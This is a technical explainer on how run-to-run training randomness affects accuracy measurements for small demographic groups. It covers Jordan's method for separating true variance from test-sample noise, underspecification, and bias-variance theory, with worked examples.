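# Does training randomness change minority-group accuracy more than majority-group accuracy?

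## Training randomness, group accuracy and what an overall figure can hide

A neural network makes predictions using a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the predictions mostly match the known answers in example data. The program chooses the starting weights and the order of the examples at random, among other things, so training the same network twice on the same data produces two slightly different models. Their overall accuracy is usually almost equal, but their accuracy on a small part of the data, such as one demographic group, often differs by much more. Training may have made one model better than the other on that group, or the test may have included too few of its members to measure accuracy precisely.

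Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, showed that a tiny change to one starting weight can produce a different model. They trained a small image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Both runs used the same random choices, but in the second they changed one starting weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, a difference in the tenth decimal place. After three passes through the training data, the two models' accuracies differed by more than ten percentage points. By the end of training they were almost equal, at 90.0% and 90.12%. In a larger experiment, they trained 100 models with every source of randomness switched on, and accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.26 percentage points. Yet on average, two of these models gave different predictions for about 10.7% of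 the 10,000 test images.

A run is one complete training of a model. Repeated runs share data, architecture and settings and differ only in randomness. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. The run-to-run spread of a figure is its standard deviation across runs on the same test set. Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained 18,600 image and forecasting models in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, using 100 seeds for each of 186 experiments. They found that the results often did not follow a bell curve, so a standard deviation can miss the occasional very bad run. They note that most studies use only three to ten runs.

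### Measured accuracy and accuracy in the population

The measured accuracy of a small group nearly always changes more between training runs than that of a large group, because each person counts for more. The exception is when every run gets nearly the whole small group right. If a test set includes 100 people from a small group, for example, each person is worth one percentage point of the group's accuracy, so if a second run gets six more of them right, the measured figure rises by six points.

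A harder question is whether the model's accuracy on the whole group from which those 100 people came varies more between runs than its accuracy on the majority. The variance of this whole-group accuracy across runs is the true run-to-run variance. Test-sample noise is the part of the run-to-run spread that exists only because the test group is finite, and it shrinks as more people are tested. People on whom the model will be used have reason to care about the true variance, but published tables mostly show the spread, which combines the two.

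In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) asked whether runs have "genuine differences in underlying quality" on whole test sets or differ only by finite-sample noise. For fully trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, the differences were almost entirely noise. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half of the test images beat the average by only 0.02% on the other half. This result is for overall accuracy on a balanced set of photographs, so it does not settle the question for a small group.

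Papers still report variation in group scores without separating its causes. *AIA²* (2026), which proposes a method for generating extra training text for groups a model handles badly, repeated its experiments with five seeds. The standard deviation of the overall score (F1, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with how often its positive calls are right) was mostly below one point, and worst-group scores varied more. The paper attributes this to worst-group scores depending on the most difficult subgroup and being sensitive to small changes in the sample. A standard deviation over five runs cannot show how much of the variation comes from difficulty and how much from sample size.

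### Where the randomness comes from

Most of the randomness is deliberate. A program draws the starting weights at random because units that started out identical would all learn the same thing. It then adjusts the weights after each small batch of training examples and reshuffles the examples for every pass, so two runs with different orders make different adjustments from the start. Many programs add dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the model does not rely too heavily on any one part. Data augmentation randomly alters the examples, for instance by cropping or flipping a photograph, to add variety to a limited dataset.

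Implementation noise is an unintended result of how computers round numbers. Because of rounding, adding *a* and *b* first and then *c* can give a very slightly different total from adding *b* and *c* first. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and their order can change from one run to the next. Developers can't control this order with a seed. They can only switch the noise off, which slows training. The slowdown was about 15% in tests by Summers and Dinneen. In the worst case reported in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), one network on an older processor needed more than seven times the usual computing time.

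Pham, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep-Learning Software Systems*, studied this noise separately from deliberate randomness. Coakley and Gundersen report that, in that study, the noise alone could shift overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. Both figures are maximums, and the single-class figure also includes any noise from that class's test sample. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, found that data order was the dominant source of variation in gaps between demographic groups.

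### What the experiments measure

The experiments on this subject use half a dozen measures, which do not all draw on the same cases.

| Measure | Meaning | Cases behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of cases the model gets right | Every test case in the group |
| False negative rate | Share of truly positive cases that the model labels negative | Only the group's positive cases |
| Average odds | Difference between two groups in true positive rate and difference in false positive rate, averaged; zero means no gap | Both groups, positive and negative cases separately |
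| AUC (area under the curve) | Chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | Pairs of one positive and one negative case |
| Word error rate | Words a speech recogniser substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the words spoken | Every word in the recordings |
| Churn | Share of test examples on which two runs give different predictions | Every test example, with no need for correct answers |

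The true positive rate is the share of positive cases the model finds, and the false positive rate is the share of negative cases it wrongly flags. A fairness gap is a difference or ratio between groups in accuracy, error rate or rate of positive decisions, and average odds is one example. A gap changes when either group's figure changes, so a large majority with stable results does not reduce the noise from a small minority.

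Churn counts changed predictions even when accuracy stays the same. If a second run corrects fifty of the first run's mistakes and makes fifty new ones, accuracy is unchanged, but a hundred people get a different decision.

### Three meanings of "minority"

Researchers call a group a minority, or under-represented, when it has few examples in the training data, few in the test data, or few with a particular label. These conditions often coincide, but not always, and assuming that they must causes much confusion.

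In CelebA, a widely used dataset of celebrity photographs, men are a large group, but few of them have the positive label in the task. By the counts that Zhuang and colleagues give, men make up about 42% of the 162,770 training images, but men with the positive label appear in only 1,387, or 0.8% of the total. Zhuang and colleagues call men heavily under-represented because of this shortage of positive labels. In a test set with the same proportions and 1,000 men, about twenty men would have the positive label. Accuracy for men would be calculated from all 1,000 images, but their false negative rate would be calculated from only those twenty, so one changed prediction among them would move the rate by five percentage points. Ganesh and colleagues use "minority" in a similar way for census data, where their under-represented group is women with the high-income label, though women are not rare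 in a census.

Researchers can also fix a group's scarcity in the test data without changing the training data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) tested speech recognisers on 2,333 utterances labelled by accent, only 51 of which came from one accent group. They then assembled a larger test set with 1,500 utterances per group. This improved the measurement, but the models' training data had not changed, so any disadvantage the accent had in training remained.

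*Fair Comparison* (Gwilliam, Teuscher and colleagues, 2021) covers the reverse case, in which training data is scarce but no group is a minority. The experiment limited every bird species to the same small number of training photographs, from one to ten, and trained ten models at each level. Overall accuracy could vary by several percentage points between runs, but it varied much less as the number of photographs rose.

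A group's accuracy can also vary between runs because its cases are hard, even when the model has plenty of examples to learn from. Gwilliam and colleagues point out that the green violetear, a bright, distinctive hummingbird, is easy to recognise, while the common tern and the elegant tern look nearly alike. A photograph adds nothing to the run-to-run spread if every run gets it right, and adds the most if half the runs get it wrong, whatever the size of its class. The researchers' dog-breed dataset has about 238 images per class and their car dataset about 83, yet the models were less accurate and less consistent on the dogs.

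Several of these often occur together. On a larger bird dataset, accuracy on some species was 35% higher in one run than in another with the same settings. That dataset has about 86 images per species, including both training and test images, so a couple of dozen photographs at most could produce that difference. Some of the species may also have had too few training images or been hard to tell apart.

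### Why the overall figure barely moves

The arithmetic starts from counting correct answers. Let group *g* make up a share w_g of the test set and let A_g be the model's accuracy on it. Correct answers in the groups add up to correct answers overall, so overall accuracy A is a weighted sum:

A = Σ w_g A_g

Every run faces the same test set, which means that the weights are constants and only the A_g vary between runs. The usual rule for the variance of a sum then gives

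Var(A) = Σ w_g² Var(A_g) + 2 Σ w_g w_h Cov(A_g, A_h)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different groups. The covariance of two groups is positive if they tend to do well in the same runs, and negative if one tends to gain where the other loses.

If a group makes up 5% of the test set and its accuracy rises by 6 points from one run to the next, overall accuracy rises by 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 points, assuming accuracy on the other 95% is unchanged. Most readers of a results table would ignore a change that small. If accuracy on the other 95% instead falls by about 0.32 points, which is also too small for most readers to notice, overall accuracy does not change at all.

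The effect is stronger over many runs, because the variance of the overall figure weights each group's variance by the square of its share. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation across runs of 3 points for the 5% group and 0.2 points for the remaining 95%, a fifteenfold difference. If the two vary independently, the variance of the overall figure is 0.0025 × 9 + 0.9025 × 0.04 = 0.0586, a standard deviation of 0.24 points. It would be 0.19 if the small group's accuracy never changed. Ten runs are too few to detect that difference with any confidence, since a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. If the two groups' accuracies have a correlation of −0.5, the overall standard deviation drops to 0.17 points, which is lower than if the small group's accuracy never changed.

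It is unclear how often groups trade off in this way. For individual test images, Jordan found that errors were close to independent across runs. One CIFAR-10 image was classified correctly in 36.2% of 60,000 runs and another in 60.7%. Both were correct in 21.83% of runs, close to the 21.97% expected if they were independent. If the same were true of people in a demographic dataset, the covariances between groups would be close to zero. Ganesh and colleagues deliberately produced a trade-off by giving trained models one more pass through the data, with the last batches arranged to contain a chosen ratio of positive to negative labels for one sex. Group accuracies moved substantially in opposite directions while overall accuracy hardly changed, except at extreme ratios. A random shuffle will seldom produce such lopsided batches, so the experiment shows that large offsetting movements are possible,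 but not that they are common.

The weight in these formulas is the group's share of the test set, not of the training data. The rare accent in the speech study made up 51 of 2,333 test utterances, or about 2%, so a 6-point change in its error rate would have moved the overall rate by roughly 0.13 points, weighting by utterance. In the rebuilt test set, its weight was about a sixth, so the same change would have moved the overall rate by about one point.

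The same identity holds for accuracies in the population, with population shares as weights. It explains why steady overall accuracy is not evidence that group accuracies are steady. Another formula is needed to tell whether a change in a group's accuracy is true variance or test-sample noise.

### Underspecification

Developers commonly choose between models by their accuracy on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that this check does not narrow the choice of model enough. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many distinct models that do equally well on held-out data. Nothing in the procedure then favours a model that also works on a particular group over one that does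 not, so the random seed may determine which one it returns.

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy was practically equal on ordinary held-out photographs. On some more specific tests, which used pixelated or blurred versions of the same photographs, accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more.

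The researchers did the same with medical images. For models that detect diabetic eye disease, performance on images from a camera type absent from the training data varied more between seeds than one would expect from the ordinary held-out test. The result most relevant to demographic groups comes from models that recognised common skin conditions in photographs. D'Amour and Heller report that accuracy within each estimated skin type varied with the seed, although overall performance was stable.

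That contrast alone is weak evidence about true variance. Patients of one skin type make up only part of the test set, so their accuracy would usually vary more than the overall figure even if every difference between runs were test-sample noise. Trained laypeople had also estimated the skin types from old photographs, possibly with some errors. The experiment is valuable as an early demonstration that group accuracy can change between runs while overall accuracy stays the same, but it does not establish that the models were truly less stable on under-represented skin types.

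The case for underspecification is stronger where the test data differ in kind from the training data, as the blurred photographs did. Jordan found almost no true variance in ordinary image classification but a large amount under such a shift. In a recent example from Ginjala and colleagues, word error rates across six seeds differed by 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the training collection and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. Results for ordinary test data are the better guide for a demographic group whose data are much like everyone else's, but testing on a group whose members resemble almost nobody in the training data is closer to testing under a shift.

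Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) later applied the idea to comparisons between models in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*. They added the variance due to seeds to the margin of error in a standard test of whether one medical imaging model beats another. In their simulation, a seed-related standard deviation of one point meant that a model had to lead by more than three points before a claim of superiority was safe. They took that one point from studies with between 16 and 188 test cases, so some of it is probably test-sample noise, and they expect it to fall on larger test sets. They also hypothesize that the problem is worse within groups defined by sex, age or hospital site, but their simulation did not include groups.

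## Separating real changes in a group's accuracy from the noise of a small test group

If a group's measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, part of that variation comes from changes in the model and part from the small number of people in the test. Researchers can estimate the two parts without testing more people if they keep each run's prediction for each person. Jordan worked out the method for whole test sets in the version of his paper presented at the 2024 ICLR machine learning conference. The mathematics doesn't require a whole test set, so the method also works for a single group.

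### Two parts of the variance

The test results for one group form a grid, with a row for each training run and a column for each person in the test. A cell contains 1 if the model from that run was wrong about that person and 0 if it was right. The average of a row is the group's error rate in that run, and the standard deviation of the row averages is the run-to-run spread. Accuracy has the same spread, since it is 1 minus the error rate. The average of a column, ε, is the share of runs that were wrong about that person. The variance within the column, called the per-example variance, is ε(1 − ε), which is at most 0.25.

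Errors on different people can also be correlated across runs. A run that learned to handle the group badly will probably get many of its members wrong, so their errors have a positive covariance. If errors on different people are independent, they cancel out over a large population, and every run has nearly the same accuracy. Jordan proved that the true run-to-run variance in accuracy is exactly the average covariance between the errors on two people picked at random from the population.

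The rest is counting. The variance of the row averages is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of columns, divided by n², where n is the number of people. Of the n² pairs, n match a person with themselves and contribute that person's own variance. The other n(n − 1) match two different people. Averaged over all the test groups that researchers might have sampled, this gives

expected run-to-run variance = (1 − 1/n) × true variance + (1/n) × average per-example variance

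The last term is very nearly equal to the test-sample noise. It halves when the number of people in the test group doubles, so in a very large group the measured variance is close to the true variance. Jordan also proved that the measured variance is on average at least as large as the true variance, so without a correction it tends to overstate how unstable a model is.

In the formula, n is the group's size in the test data. The per-example variance reflects how difficult the group's cases are, and it is high if many people are borderline. The group's size in the training data is not in the formula, so it can matter only by raising the true variance or by making more people borderline.

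Suppose two groups have the same true spread in accuracy (the square root of the true variance) of 0.5 points and the same average per-example variance of 0.05. If the first group has 10,000 people in the test, its measured spread would be about 0.55 points. If the second has 100, its measured spread would be about 2.3 points, four times as large, even though the model is equally stable on both groups. A small test group can also hide a real difference. If the second group's true spread were twice as large, at 1 point, its measured spread would only rise to about 2.4 points.

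### Estimating the true variance

Rearranging the formula gives Jordan's estimator of the true variance:

n/(n − 1) × [Var(test error) − (1/n²) Σ Var(error on example i)]

The first term in the brackets is the variance of the group's error rate across runs. The second is what that variance would be if the model's errors on different group members were independent. Both should use the same runs and the same divisor, the number of runs minus one.

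Suppose a model's accuracy on a group of 200 people has a spread of 3 points across runs, and the average per-example variance is 0.08, as it would be if two thirds of the people got the same result in every run and each of the others got a wrong result in 40% of runs. The observed variance is 0.03² = 0.0009 and the noise is 0.08/200 = 0.0004. The difference is 0.0005, which the factor 200/199 barely changes, and its square root gives a true spread of about 2.2 points. More than half of the observed variance is therefore real. With only ten runs, though, the uncertainty in the observed variance would be almost as large as the estimated true variance, so the finding would be weak.

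The estimate can be negative, even though a variance cannot. It equals the average covariance between the errors on two different people in the test group, and covariances can be negative. If the true variance is zero, an estimator that is right on average must sometimes fall below zero to balance the times it lands above. A small negative result therefore means the data show no sign of true variance. Researchers who replace negative values with zero before averaging over several groups will make the groups look less stable than they are.

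The same method works for a false negative rate, with n as the number of positive cases in the group. It also works for a fairness gap between two groups. The gap's true variance is the sum of the groups' true variances minus twice their covariance. Only the variances need correcting, because the covariance between the two measured accuracies is already right on average. Nobody is in both groups, so no person's own variance contributes to the covariance.

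The test examples must be independent draws from the population. Ten clinical notes from one patient, or ten recordings of one speaker, are not independent. The model may get all ten right in one run and all ten wrong in another, and the noise from testing only one person would then look like true variance. Averaging each person's results and treating each person as one example fixes this. Jordan notes that the proof works for almost any error measure, so it still holds when an example's score is an average between 0 and 1.

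### A shortcut based on the error rate

Published tables seldom include each person's predictions. For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan derived a formula that needs only the error rate. If there is no true variance, the variance of the measured error rate is about

error/(2n)

With 10% error and 10,000 people, the variance is 0.1/20,000 = 0.000005, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.22 percentage points. With 100 people, the variance is 0.0005 and the standard deviation is about 2.2 points. Measured accuracy could therefore vary ten times as much between runs for the small group as for the large one, even if no run is truly more accurate than another.

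The shortcut depends on a condition called class-wise calibration, which Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues defined in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021). If the condition holds, 70% of the people whom 70% of runs label positive really are positive, and the same goes for every other percentage. When a share q of runs label a person positive, the per-example variance is q(1 − q), whatever the right answer is. Under calibration, a share q of the people with this q are positive, and 1 − q of the runs get them wrong, while the remaining 1 − q are negative, and q of the runs get them wrong. The error rate for the whole set is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, exactly twice the per-example variance.

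Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into "positive" and "negative" in every possible way. The predicted spreads closely matched the measured ones, with an R² of 0.996. The predicted variances had about 1/70 the squared error of those from the usual binomial formula, error × (1 − error)/n, which treats every image as equally likely to be misclassified. For tasks with more than two classes, Jordan proved only a lower bound on the variance.

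A model can meet the condition on the whole test set and fail it within a group. Suppose that 90% of the people whom 90% of runs label positive are in fact positive, but only 60% are in one small group. If that group supplies 5% of these people, a figure of 91.6% for everyone else is enough to bring the total to 90%. Within the group, the error rate is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42%, and the shortcut puts the noise for 100 such people at 4.6 points. The real noise is 3 points, because most runs make the same mistakes, which add much to the error rate but little to the variance. A researcher who measured a spread of 4.6 points and trusted the shortcut would attribute all of it to noise and miss a true spread of about 3.5 points. If the runs' votes were too cautious for a group, the shortcut would underestimate the noise and suggest instability that did not exist.

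Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their calibration on CIFAR-10's test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken photographs from another collection. On both, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. They found the same pattern on two other image collections. They did not test demographic groups, but a group with many borderline cases, or one unlike most of the training data, shares a feature that went with poor calibration in these experiments. Kirsch and Gal also point out that checking calibration on new data requires the correct answers.

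The shortcut does not work for a false negative rate. That rate covers only positive cases, so the share of positives is 100% at every level of agreement, and the condition cannot hold unless the runs make no errors. For example, if 90% of runs identify each positive case, the per-example variance is 0.09, but half the error rate is 0.05.

Churn avoids this problem when a paper reports it by group. In a two-way task, two runs disagree about a person with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the per-example variance whether or not the runs are calibrated. Dividing a group's churn by 2n therefore gives the group's test-sample noise. The full estimator doesn't need calibration either, because it uses the variances observed across runs.

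### The split-half check and AUC

A simpler check, which needs no formula for the noise, is to divide the group's test cases at random into two halves and calculate each run's accuracy on both. If the model's accuracy on the group really changes between runs, accuracy on the two halves will tend to rise and fall together. If the differences are only noise, a run that does well on one half will be no better than average on the other. Jordan used this check to show that the quarter of CIFAR-10 runs with the highest accuracy on one half of the test images had almost no advantage on the other half. In networks trained only briefly, however, accuracies on the two halves were strongly correlated.

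The covariance between the two halves estimates the true variance, because it uses only pairs of people from different halves. Averaged over all possible equal splits, it equals Jordan's estimator. The correlation is easier to read but can mislead, because noise in each half pulls it towards zero. In the group of 200 above, with a true spread of 2.2 points, the correlation between halves of 100 would be about 0.39. Ten runs would usually be too few to distinguish that from zero.

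Split halves are most useful for measures that are not simple averages over people. The most common of these is AUC, which is computed over pairs of one positive and one negative case. *Machine Learning Assessment* (2019) calls it a two-sample statistic and the error rate a one-sample statistic. A group with 20 positive and 180 negative cases has 3,600 pairs, but they are not independent because each positive case appears in 180 of them. Using 3,600 as n in Jordan's estimator would therefore greatly underestimate the noise.

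To use split halves, a researcher would divide the positive and negative cases separately into two sets, each with 10 positives and 90 negatives, and calculate each run's AUC in both. Nobody appears in both sets, so the covariance between the two AUCs across runs is an unbiased estimate of the true variance of AUC. The estimate is imprecise because each half has only ten positive cases. It will vary a good deal with the split, so averaging over many random splits helps.

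Radiology has an older method for the same problem. When several doctors read the same set of scans, their AUCs differ partly because some doctors are better and partly because the set is small. *Training variability in the evaluation of automated classifiers* (Chen and Gallas, 2010) showed that the same analysis works with models trained on different training sets in place of doctors and test cases in place of scans. It also fits runs with different seeds, since they are all tested on the same cases.

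*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes a common model, the Obuchowski–Rockette model. Each reader's measured AUC is the sum of an overall average, the reader's own effect and an error. The errors are correlated across readers because they all read the same cases. Analysts estimate the size and correlation of the errors with a method such as the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the cases. Shared error raises or lowers all the readers' AUCs together, so it does not add to the variance between readers. Subtracting only the variance of the unshared error from the variance between readers therefore leaves the variance of the readers' own effects. If the readers are training runs, this is the true run-to-run variance.

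### How precisely a test measures one model

Evaluation uncertainty, a separate quantity, is how much a fixed model's measured accuracy would change if the test had included other people from the same group. Researchers estimate it from a single run, usually with a bootstrap over test examples, though for plain accuracy the binomial formula gives nearly the same answer. A model with 10% error on 100 people has an evaluation uncertainty of √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 points, whereas the run-to-run spread without any true variance was 2.2 points.

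Retraining a model leaves the same people in the test, so the spread in accuracy between training runs doesn't include the uncertainty that comes from which people were chosen. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same point about tests of language models. Wang calls the uncertainty from the choice of questions data noise, and repeating a test on the same questions never shows it. In one example, two models take 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model gave the same answers every time the test was repeated, the test would be far too small to show that either is better.

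The group of 100 with 10% error has a variance of 9 squared points. If the calibration condition holds and there is no true variance, 5 of these appear as variation between retraining runs and 4 do not. Averaging over a thousand runs would remove the 5 and leave the 4, so the group's average accuracy would still be uncertain by 2 points. A researcher therefore needs the evaluation uncertainty to show that a model is less accurate on a group, however many runs there are, and the true variance to show that it is less stable on that group. A wide bootstrap interval does not measure stability, since a model that never changed would have one too.

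*Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* (Yata, Jena and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard diabetes model with one trained to disregard age, using records of 768 women. The main test set had 154 patients, of whom 13 were over 50, and only nine of those had diabetes. Recall (the true positive rate) for the over-50s rose from 55.6% with the standard model to 77.8% with the other. Each of the nine patients accounts for 11.1 percentage points, so the whole gain came from correctly identifying two more patients. By the binomial formula, the evaluation uncertainty of the 55.6% figure is about 17 points.

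The researchers saw this problem and repeated the experiment with five seeds. The gap between the age groups with the highest and lowest recall averaged 32.8 points for the standard model and 30.3 for the other, with a standard deviation above 27 points. Each seed also divided the patients differently between training and testing, so that standard deviation is not a run-to-run spread as defined here. The splits were not balanced by age, so the number of older patients with diabetes could also change. The result is good evidence that a single split is unreliable, but it cannot show how much retraining alone would have changed the model.

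For groups this small, the usual formulas can also understate the uncertainty. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that the estimated variance falls towards zero when a small group's observed rate is close to 0 or 1. If a model gets all 20 people in a group right, the binomial formula gives an uncertainty of zero. A bootstrap does too, because every resample contains only correct answers. But a model with a true error rate of 10% would get all 20 right about one time in eight. The paper proposes a Bayesian test for such cases. This problem with the bootstrap qualifies the advice in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), which recommends bootstrap intervals for sparse groups because the variance of a group's average is inversely proportional to the number of people in it.

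### What Jordan found

Jordan applied the estimator to several kinds of model, including BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to a task with a short extra round of training called fine-tuning. BERT's task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, with 3,668 training examples and 1,725 test examples.

| Model and test data | Runs | Measured spread (points) | Estimated true spread (points) |
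|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes through the training data | 60,000 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 60,000 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 2.24 | 2.08 |

For fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, the true variance in accuracy was about a twentieth of the measured variance. Independent errors alone would have produced a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the 0.149 observed. For networks trained for only four passes through the data, independent errors would have produced 0.22 points, well below the 0.56 observed, so those networks did differ in quality.

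BERT-base and BERT-large were tested on the same examples, and the accuracy of both varied enough between runs to worry a careful reader of a table of group results. Subtracting the true variance leaves about 0.8 points of noise for each model. That noise made up nearly all of BERT-base's spread, and picking its best 15% of runs on one set of examples gained only 0.09 points on another. Noise was a small part of the spread for BERT-large, whose runs tended to do well on one set if they did well on the other.

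A large change in the true variance can also barely affect the measured spread. When Jordan doubled the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, the estimated true variance on CIFAR-10 rose fivefold, but the measured spread rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points.

These results do not rule out large true variance in a small group's accuracy. By the weighted sum given earlier, a true spread of 0.033 points over a whole test set could come from a spread of 0.66 points in a group that makes up 5% of it, or 3.3 points in a group that makes up 1%, if accuracy on everyone else never changes. The group's spread could be even larger if its accuracy tends to rise when accuracy on everyone else falls.

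The near-independence of individual errors also doesn't settle whether a group's accuracy really changes between training runs. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of CIFAR-10 test images, Jordan found only five for which the chance of getting both right differed by more than two percentage points from what independence implies. But an average covariance of only 0.0005, or a twentieth of a percentage point, is enough to produce the true spread of 2.2 points in the group of 200. A shift that small would not show up in any one pair, but it adds up across all the pairs in a group. The five pairs were of images that look alike, which suggests that we should expect shared errors among people who resemble one another in ways that affect the model's predictions.

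### Groups unlike most of the training data

The clearest exceptions came from test images that were of a different kind from the training images. Jordan tested the 1,000 ImageNet networks on five collections. The true spread was 0.034 points on the standard test photographs and 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection meant to match them. On three collections designed to differ from those photographs, it was 0.179 points (ObjectNet), 0.181 (ImageNet-R) and 0.257 (ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings). Each of these three has at least six times the true variance of ImageNet-V2 and 28 to 58 times that of the standard photographs.

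Networks that were interchangeable on ordinary photographs were therefore not interchangeable on drawings. Jordan's *Calibrated Chaos*, an earlier version of the paper, called variance between runs "harmless and inevitable" in its title, but an appendix to the published version limits "harmless" to data like the training data. Runs that did better on one unusual collection of images seldom did better on another. The exception was ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many drawings, but even their correlation was modest (R² = 0.14).

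Testing on a demographic group that resembles little of the training data is similar to testing under a distribution shift. Models from different training runs may generalize from the majority to this group in different ways. Jordan did not study demographic groups, so this is an analogy, and he describes the reason for the extra variance under a distribution shift as unknown.

Such instability is also hard to detect in a small test group. Even the drawings had a true spread of only about a quarter of a point. For a two-way task with 10% error, test-sample noise falls to that level only when the test includes about 7,600 people from the group. Instability as large as BERT-large's would match the noise in a group of about 120. Testing a majority and a minority on equal numbers of people, as in the experiment on clinical notes discussed later, removes the effect of test-group size, but the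 groups may still differ in how many of their members are borderline.

Later work on noise in testing has focused on benchmarks for language models. Madaan, Singh and colleagues measured variation across seeds, among other things, in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). Wang objects that such figures leave out data noise. He also warns that averaging the per-question variances works when a finished model answers each question independently at random, but fails for training seeds because one seed affects every question. This is consistent with Jordan's analysis, in which the shared effect of a seed is the true variance.

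Wang also compared pairs of models trained identically except for the seed and counted how many pairs differed significantly. On a benchmark labelled "nq", more pairs did than chance would produce, which suggests true variance. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the best ending for a passage, fewer did than chance would produce, which is the pattern that makes Jordan's estimator negative. Pairs that share a model are not independent, so either result could partly be luck. *Measured or Real?* (2026) argues more generally that researchers usually assume a measurement is reliable across seeds when they should test whether it is. None of these papers estimates the true variance for a demographic group.

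## Why a model could be less stable on groups with few training examples

Jordan's estimator can show that a model is less stable on one group than on another, but not why. A common explanation is that a model with few examples of a group relies heavily on each one when making predictions for that group, so small changes in training change those predictions more. Statistical theory supports part of this explanation. But most of the theory is about a different kind of randomness, and in some cases it predicts that a very small group will be more stable than a larger one.

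### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divided a group's average error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that remains even with the optimal prediction, the best one possible from the recorded information, because people with identical records can have different outcomes. The other two parts depend on the main prediction, which is the one most models would make for a person if researchers trained the same kind of model on many samples from one population. Bias is the error from main predictions that differ from the optimal ones. Variance is the contribution of individual models that depart from the main prediction.

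For squared error, bias, variance and noise add up to the expected error. For right-or-wrong predictions, variance is subtracted wherever the main prediction differs from the optimal one. Suppose there is no noise and 80% of models are right about one person. The bias is 0 and the variance is 0.2, so the error is 0.2. If only 20% are right about another person, the bias is 1 and the variance is still 0.2, but the error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, because the models that disagree with the majority are right. A group's error rate is therefore a poor measure of how stable its predictions are.

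Chen and colleagues note that a flexible model's variance can differ between groups if one group has fewer training examples or more widely varying features. They predicted high incomes from census records and found that the gap in false negative rate between women and men shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. This result doesn't isolate the variance of predictions for women, because it is a change in average error and both sexes gained examples.

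Their variance also leaves out seeds, since they assume that the same data always produce the same model. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, separated the two sources:

total variance = average variance across seeds on a fixed training set + variance across training sets of the seed-averaged prediction

Only the first term measures seed randomness. Neal estimated both terms by training 100 simple networks of each width, with ten seeds on each of ten training sets. Once the networks were wide enough, the seed term shrank as width increased, while the data term levelled off and made up most of the total. A theory about which data were sampled could therefore explain most of the variance in wide networks but almost none of the variation between runs. Neal did not break the results down by group.

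Both terms describe predictions for individual people, so they resemble Jordan's per-example variance more than the true run-to-run variance. If errors on different people were independent, scarce data could raise a group's churn while leaving its true variance near zero.

### A regression model with exact answers

Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-Play*, work through a model in which the effect of group size has an exact formula. The model knows only which group a person belongs to. Each training label is the group's true average, θ_g, plus random noise with variance σ². Ridge regression estimates one number per group, with a penalty λ that pulls each estimate towards zero. The estimate is the sum of the group's n_g labels divided by n_g + λ, as if λ extra people with a label of zero had joined the group. This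 gives

squared bias = (λθ_g)² / (n_g + λ)²

variance = σ²n_g / (n_g + λ)²

The table uses λ = 10, θ_g = 1 and σ² = 1. For the last column, suppose a lender approves everyone in the group if the estimate is above 0.5. Since the true average is 1, approval is the right decision.

| Training examples in the group | Squared bias | Variance | Training sets that lead to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.826 | 0.008 | Almost none |
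| 3 | 0.592 | 0.018 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.063 | 0.019 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.008 | Almost all |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | Almost all |

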